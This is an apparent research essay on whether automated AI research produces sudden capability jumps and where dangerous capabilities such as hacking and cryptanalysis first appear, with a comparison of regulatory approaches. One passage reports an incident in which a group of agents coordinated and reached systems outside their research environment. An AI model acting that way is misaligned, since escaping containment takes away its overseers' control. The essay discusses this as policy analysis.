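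Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times more labour but no more computers. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, its research effort grows about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it further than that. Data from leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 don't settle which case is closer to the truth. One way of fitting the data puts the elasticity above 1, while another, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, puts it below 1.

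Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees some evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra computers. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in the company's training compute had not sped up. But we would also expect a doubling if computing power capped the speed-up at, say, five times the old pace, and Davidson considers such a cap plausible.

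Some improvements also help much more in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson imagines a method that raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that couldn't expand its runs would miss most of the benefit. Davidson expects this to matter little for forecasts, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time.

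Each new model also takes time to design and train. Ord shows that if every trip around the feedback loop takes the same time, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. For that to happen, the time per trip must shrink toward zero quickly enough.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers double the researchers' own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model predicts infinite speed by then. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, computers are instead 32 times as fast after four years. They then speed up 16-fold every year, which is extraordinarily fast but still exponential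 growth.

Long release cycles can make progress look more sudden than it is. Ord warns that self-improving AI could bring larger gains in capability with each release. If a company made three years' worth of progress in the six months between two releases, the public would see a jump even if the company's internal models had improved smoothly.

### Would millions of small groups make jumps common?

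The 2019 study suggests another route to sudden progress. If small, independent groups produce most disruptive work, and AI makes them cheap to run, a company could run millions. Disruptive discoveries might then come so often that discontinuities (jumps in capability far beyond the earlier trend) would become common.

Going by the raw figures from 2019, if 1,000 people each wrote a solo paper, about 86 of the papers would be among the most disruptive 5 percent. If the same people wrote one paper per team of ten, only one or two would be. This comparison assumes that one person can finish a paper as quickly as ten can, and that team size caused the whole difference in disruption. The average effect of team size shrank to almost nothing after adjustments, and nobody has published an adjusted figure for the most disruptive papers.

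Millions of agents running on the same model would not be millions of independent groups, either, because their attempts would be similar. In the calculation with correlated attempts, similarity removed much of the benefit of extra attempts, although a huge number of them could still produce a rare success.

Someone also has to recognise the successes. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a real breakthrough, and an automatic check passes every breakthrough but also wrongly passes 1 percent of the failures. Out of a million attempts, about 11,000 would pass, and only 1,000 of those would be breakthroughs. Human experts would have to sort through all 11,000 to find them. Lean can do this sorting for mathematical proofs, but most research has no such check.

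In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had advanced agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that humans at AI companies still choose the research goals and validate the results, although some of those companies' leaders say the singularity has begun.

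Even if AI produced frequent disruptive discoveries, they would soon stop counting as discontinuities. If routine work raises a measure of capability by one point a year, a discovery that adds 100 points at once is a jump equal to a century of progress. But if a discovery of that size came every month, capability would rise by about 1,200 points a year, and each discovery would equal only a month of progress at the new rate. Progress would then look like a steep slope rather than a series of jumps, and the surprise would come when the slope changed.

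### Where did past jumps come from?

The argument also assumes that disruptive work coincides with jumps in capability. The disruption index can't show whether it does, because it measures what later papers cite, not how well anything works.

For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. They measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same point. Ten events were clearly jumps of more than a century.

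One sudden jump was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which a known material could do this rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin, or roughly 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 140 years.

This advance took two steps, neither of which involved a giant project. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two researchers at IBM, found superconductivity in a ceramic, while earlier records had come from metals and alloys. Their discovery opened a new field and won them a Nobel Prize, but it raised the record temperature by only about 12 degrees. The much larger jump came months later, when a team of nine reported replacing one element in the ceramic with another. The larger team got the bigger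 jump by developing the pair's more original idea.

Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. The bombs of 1945 released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as conventional explosives, a jump that AI Impacts equates to thousands of years of earlier progress. The Manhattan Project, which built them, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But it depended on the discovery that uranium atoms can split, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in a two-author paper in 1939. That discovery changed physicists' ideas, but the power of explosives didn't jump until thousands of people had spent years building factories to separate the materials for the bombs.

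Most of the other eight events were also large construction or military projects. They included a giant steamship, two telegraph cables under the Atlantic, a suspension bridge and the first intercontinental missile. Some of these set records simply because somebody paid for something much bigger than before. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a company suddenly spending far more on a training run.

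We can't use these cases to estimate how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts looked partly at trends where people already suspected a jump. Trends in size and explosive power also favour large projects more than trends in software would. But the cases do show that a jump doesn't require a small group, and that a small group's disruptive idea may produce no jump until a larger group develops it.

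### Has more research brought more disruption?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption score fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. Science grew over the same period, which suggests that adding researchers does not reliably produce more disruption.

Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that gaps in the records had produced the decline. Papers with no recorded references have a D of 1 as soon as anyone cites them, and they are more common among older papers. If 10 percent of papers from 1945 and 1 percent of papers from 2010 had no recorded references, and all the others had an average D of zero, the overall average would fall by 90 percent, from 0.10 to 0.01, even if science hadn't changed.

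Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline was still statistically significant when they used their critics' data, index and statistical model. They estimated that it was about as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one. If they are right, missing references may exaggerate the decline but can't explain all of it.

The 2026 inventory by Wu, Wu and colleagues supports Park, Leahey and Funk, since most of its 105 studies found a decline, but those three are also among its five authors. The studies are also not fully independent. They were selected from 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known papers on disruption, and 20 of the 105 use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. If D falls because reference lists get longer, it will fall in all 20.

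Studies that don't use citations are therefore more useful. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compared the features of 4,114 car models and 12,554 mobile products and found that early products were the most disruptive. But a measure of disruption based on similarity may fall even if designers are as inventive as ever, because each new phone has more earlier phones that it might resemble.

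The decline has exceptions, including one in AI, where a study in the inventory found that research papers became more disruptive after 2014. But another found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades in nearly every part of the field. Wu, Wu and colleagues point out that Petersen's study, which found no clear trend, began in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline.

For the question of quantity, the number of highly disruptive papers matters more than the average. According to the inventory, Li and colleagues found that the share of papers with a positive D fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent by 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Scientists were publishing many times more papers in 2020 than in 1965. Taken at face value, this means λ is close to zero for disruptive work, so adding researchers brings more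 development but hardly any more disruption.

That conclusion may be too strong, for two reasons. Longer reference lists push scores towards zero, which could hide a growing number of disruptive papers. And D mostly measures whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, so the number of high scores may be limited. A field with one standard method can replace it only so many times in a decade, no matter how many people are trying. In that case, a million AI researchers might not raise the number of highly disruptive papers much either, but they could still make each replacement a bigger improvement.

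### Has AI progress already jumped?

The most striking recent evidence of a sudden change comes from OpenAI. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers track progress in this stage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is left with at each step, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record and proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

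Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual drop in perplexity itself grew from 2 percent to 14 percent.

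This is a change of slope rather than a single jump, as we would expect if useful discoveries had become more frequent. But having many AI researchers may not be the cause. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the acceleration came mostly from a backlog. OpenAI had struggled for two years to do larger pretraining runs, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research arriving together. OpenAI could then have expanded its runs quickly because it already had the computers.

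Two years of progress at the old rate would lower log perplexity by only 0.044, about as much as three and a half months at the new rate. So a backlog of ordinary size can't explain an acceleration that lasted much longer than that. But the old rate was low partly because of the delay, and the larger runs would also have helped, so gw's explanation remains plausible.

A fall in perplexity also doesn't translate directly into capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), points out that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

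Reasoning models could also explain Anthropic's recent speed-up. In a 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the pace of progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, which may have been the same speed-up a year later. If so, one new method sped up both companies, and the number of AI researchers had little to do with it.

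Not all progress depends on very new methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Collecting and filtering data is mostly steady, developmental work that a company can divide among many agents. But the tests were small, so they would miss improvements that appear only in large training runs.

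### Do forecasts consider how agents are organised?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted strongly to METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent. All the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

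One method behind these forecasts extends the recent trend in AI's research taste, or its ability to choose promising experiments. Others extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, or the speed-up that employees report. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group's main model also draws on how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue AI companies earn. None of these quantities describes how agents are divided into groups or what they tell one another.

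If progress were proportional to research input and a 1.7-fold speed-up came entirely from extra copies, the parallelisation penalty means the company would need the equivalent of 2.9 times as many researchers with a λ of 0.5, and 14 times as many with a λ of 0.2. If agents mostly made the existing researchers faster, they would only need to work 1.7 times as fast.

The forecasts could be too cautious as well as too bold because they leave out organisation. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and finds a better way to divide their work, which raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6. Its research input would rise by a factor of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, with no new agents or better model. A gain like that could arrive within days, because the agents would already exist. So any sudden jump might come from a change in how the agents work together rather than from adding more of them.

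Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They are sceptical of forecasts based on easily checked tasks, and plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended research. Their argument doesn't depend on how agents are organised. But if they are right about open-ended tasks, organising agents better would help most in fields such as mathematics, where a company can check the results, and less where it has to wait for human judgement.

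### Will the next intelligence explosion be social?

In their 2026 essay, Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. They reject the idea of a single machine that makes itself ever more intelligent. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent, language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and law allowed institutions to do things that no member understood in full. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding how they served the wider economy.

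Some researchers expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and then combine the results. The copies could divide their own parts in the same way. A society of people and agents would need rules and institutions, much as a court needs a judge and a jury no matter who fills those roles.

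James Evans also co-wrote the 2019 study, which seems to point the other way because it links large teams to developmental work. The two claims are compatible if a large society consists of many small teams, since the 2019 study compared the sizes of teams, not the number of teams in a society. Research by the economist Michael Kremer, which Ord cites, provides some historical support for the advantages of a large population. Kremer found that over the past million years, human populations and economies grew faster when there were more people. A growing population could have produced more ideas even if every team stayed small.

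But the essay makes a historical argument, with no growth rate or forecast that data could contradict. According to the essay, researchers have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and roles affect human groups, but have applied almost none of that work to AI reasoning. This gap is a good reason to run experiments, but it also means the thesis is still largely untested.

The network scientist Petter Holme offers a friendly objection in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and Holme takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with group size. Perhaps the two now cancel out, which would leave both people and agents stuck at roughly the present state of knowledge. Holme also doubts that analogies with human society will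 stay useful as companies train agents to behave less like people, and distrusts predictions of breakthroughs from those with a stake in them. Evans and the essay's two other authors work with a research team at Google.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that agents can get past what people already know. They are weaker evidence that working as a society made this possible, because OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents also had a new model and an enormous computing budget. Proofs are also unusually well protected from shared mistakes, because Lean will reject a mistaken argument however many agents agree on it. A group studying economics or medicine could believe a mistake for years.

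## Where would new dangerous capabilities first appear?

The 2019 study could also influence where regulators look for danger. A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. Someone who accepts the study's finding might argue as follows:

1. A new dangerous capability is a disruptive advance.
2. Disruptive advances come from small teams.
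3. So regulators who watch only a few large AI developers are looking in the wrong place.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that these small teams work outside the large developers. Most of the public evidence for testing the argument comes from hacking and from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private.

### Is a dangerous capability a disruptive advance?

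Researchers call an advance disruptive based on what later authors cite, but the danger of a capability depends on what people can do with it. A modest improvement to a familiar method can be dangerous if it supplies the one thing an attacker still lacks.

Suppose a break-in takes ten steps. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time gets through all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the next model completes each step 95 percent of the time, it gets through all ten about 60 percent of the time. That is ordinary progress on each step, but it means the break-in now usually succeeds instead of usually failing.

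Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges but significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute called the model a step up in a field where performance was already rising quickly.

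Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found in other technologies.

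It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for these partners included up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. In curl, one of the most heavily audited software libraries, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

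In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Mythos's abilities fit the earlier trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. If so, this dangerous capability came from making a familiar kind of model bigger, which is developmental work that only a large company can afford.

A major advance can also pose no immediate danger. In November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption standards rely on lattice problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), unreleased Claude models found a quantum attack on some of these problems.

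The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) presents an expert panel's review of the attack. Against the current US standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already need far more than anyone has. It is an advance because the computation it needs grows so slowly as the problems get bigger.

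A new attack can be far faster than the old one and still be too slow to run. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ n)². When n is 256, the new attack is far slower, taking 2⁶⁴⁰ steps compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the old one. When n is 4,096, the new attack is far faster, taking 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but nobody could run either.

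The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether this will make the standards easier to break. If it does, the danger will come from later work that builds on the original result. Anthropic's other lattice results strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice cryptography, so the research also helped defenders.

### Is one person with a strong model a small team?

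The claim that small teams are more disruptive is contested even in human science, where different measures produce opposite results. With AI, it is also unclear what counts as a small team.

A good example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message or website is genuine) designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers include researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it yet.

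Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a small version of HAWK, it cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. One Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, supervised several agents running on Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at customer prices.

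This supports part of the small-team argument, since one person and some agents found a weakness that many experts had missed. But the attack built closely on other researchers' proof that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible. The agents found such a symmetry. Later papers may well cite the proof and the attack together, which would make the attack look developmental.

Having more than one agent also mattered. Two of them investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other worked out how to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked.

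Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude initially responded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and its early runs found nothing. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, though still far too slow to use. A thousand copies of the model might all have stopped for the same reason, so one human instruction may have helped more than many extra agents would have.

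The two results also differed in how easy they were to check. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it works, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by a cryptographer, describes the two results as "very different in quality". Small groups can get the most from AI when they can easily test its answers, as an attacker often can.

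The HAWK project involved very few people but substantial computing power. Assuming Mythos Preview performs 2 trillion operations for each token it writes, the AES attack took about a billion output tokens, or 2 × 10²¹ operations. California's main AI safety law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 50,000 times as many. If Mythos Preview is one of them, a large company had already done nearly all the computing behind these discoveries when it trained the model.

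Training compute limits who can build a model with a new capability, and few companies can train one like Mythos Preview. Who can use that capability later depends on the cost of running the model, and many groups could find $100,000.

### Unreleased models at large laboratories

The public evidence points most strongly to unreleased or restricted models at large laboratories. The HAWK and lattice results both came from such models, as did a discovery that may matter more. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

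The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They haven't said how many people or agents took part, or whether both companies found the same weaknesses. If both found the same ones, the strength of the models probably mattered more than any one team's insight.

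More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some people at the companies want to reserve future models for internal use. That would keep new capabilities from outside attackers for longer, but also hide them from outside researchers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

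This evidence is lopsided because AI companies often announce what their models can do, while a criminal group or intelligence agency that discovered a similar capability would probably keep it secret.

### Small groups using a company's model

Once a company gives customers access to a model, far more people can look for dangerous uses. They have different knowledge and aims from the company's staff, so some may try things that nobody tested before release. A dangerous capability could therefore appear first outside the company.

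The HAWK project shows how little specialist knowledge such a group might need. But its researcher worked at Anthropic and could use a model that most people could not. Outsiders usually get a weaker model, or the same one later with more safeguards. For example, OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

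### Groups using downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. As long as the best downloadable models trail the best of those whose weights are kept private, groups that run downloaded models will be later to gain any capability that depends on a stronger model. But they may be the first to misuse it, because no company is watching what they do.

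How much later is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program or exploiting it, so this doesn't show that those models match Mythos Preview. But a group could make up for a weaker model by running it many more times. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

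### Unplanned behaviour in large groups of agents

A dangerous capability could also appear without anyone looking for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a group of agents coordinated their actions and reached systems outside the company's research environment during internal tests in July 2026.

Neither half of the small-team argument fits this case well, because many agents took part and no person had chosen the result. Developers who test one agent at a time could miss a capability that appears only when many agents work together. But the incident began inside a large developer, so regulators who watch such companies would have been looking in the right place, if the company had to tell them.

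### What would different rules catch?

Regulators could decide whom to watch based on the computing power used to train a model, the computing power used to run it, or who has access. They could also require companies to report incidents. The table compares these approaches for each place where a capability might appear.

| Where it appears | Training compute | Running compute | Access limits | Incident reporting |
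|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model at a large laboratory | Covers the developer | Catches only large runs | Miss authorised staff | Misses discoveries that cause no incident |
| Small group using a company's model | Covers the developer, not the user | Misses cheap projects | Can stop or slow the group | Depends on the company noticing |
| Group using downloaded weights | Covers the original developer at most | Misses private computers | Miss it entirely | Usually misses it |
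| Unplanned behaviour in a large group of agents | Covers the developer | Catches it if the group is large enough | Work only if the agents can't get round them | Catches it only under a broad definition |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, mainly uses training compute to define which models it covers. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each model they release. Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold have lighter duties.

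The law can also apply to unreleased models. It covers a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025). Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

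But a group that only runs someone else's model trains nothing, so the threshold doesn't cover it. According to FBM's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, the expert report that laid the groundwork for SB 53 warned that fixed thresholds can miss risky small models and catch harmless large ones. From January 2027, a state agency must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

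SB 53's threshold does not count the computing power used to run a model. A rule that counted it would flag a project like OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which cost several million dollars to run. The threshold would have to be about $100,000 to flag the HAWK project. A company whose 500 programmers each used $200 of AI a month would reach that threshold in a month, so regulators would have to sort through many harmless customers.

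Access limits are mostly the companies' own choice, and they can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, responded to the July incident, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked much of the work. Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Fortune (2026) reported.

Incident reporting has the widest gap between what it could catch and what it catches now. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that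 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A California official told a hearing in August that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The HAWK attack wouldn't have to be reported under any of these four categories either, because the agents did what the researcher asked and harmed nobody. Anthropic still told HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government an advance copy of its results.

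The summaries of internal risk could fill part of this gap. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that has to report only the assessments it chooses to make has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. They propose regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum standards, and wider reporting of unexpected behaviour, even when nobody gets hurt.

The law may soon change. In September, California's governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). A draft bill proposed in Congress in June would instead override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

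### Watch the largest developers, or everyone else?

A small team that needs the strongest model will usually find it inside one of a few companies, so a regulator who watches those companies also watches their small teams. The case for concentrating on the largest developers therefore doesn't depend on whether large teams are more or less disruptive. These companies are also few enough for officials to get to know each one well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that they hold much of the relevant expertise, and supports letting them design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims.

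Those checks are still weak. Moses points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that California doesn't require outside audits. Watching a few companies also gives early warning of a capability but doesn't stop it from spreading. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the capabilities of its own.

The case for a wider approach depends on this spread, so it would hold even if every dangerous capability first appeared in a large laboratory. After a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Regulators could ask for tests before publication, but a developer in another country might ignore them. They could also monitor the users of private models, though this would reduce privacy and hinder legitimate research to some extent. Anyone determined to avoid the monitoring could download an open model instead.

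Spreading defences may be more practical than spreading oversight. Stronger encryption and faster repairs help whether the attack is found by a laboratory, a criminal group or unsupervised agents. The expert panel on lattices recommended designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace a broken encryption scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

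The two approaches work best in sequence, because defenders can only use the time before a laboratory's discovery spreads if someone tells them about it. The panel urged AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, along with the work that went into them. Such records would also let people outside Anthropic count the failed projects behind a success like HAWK, which they cannot do today.
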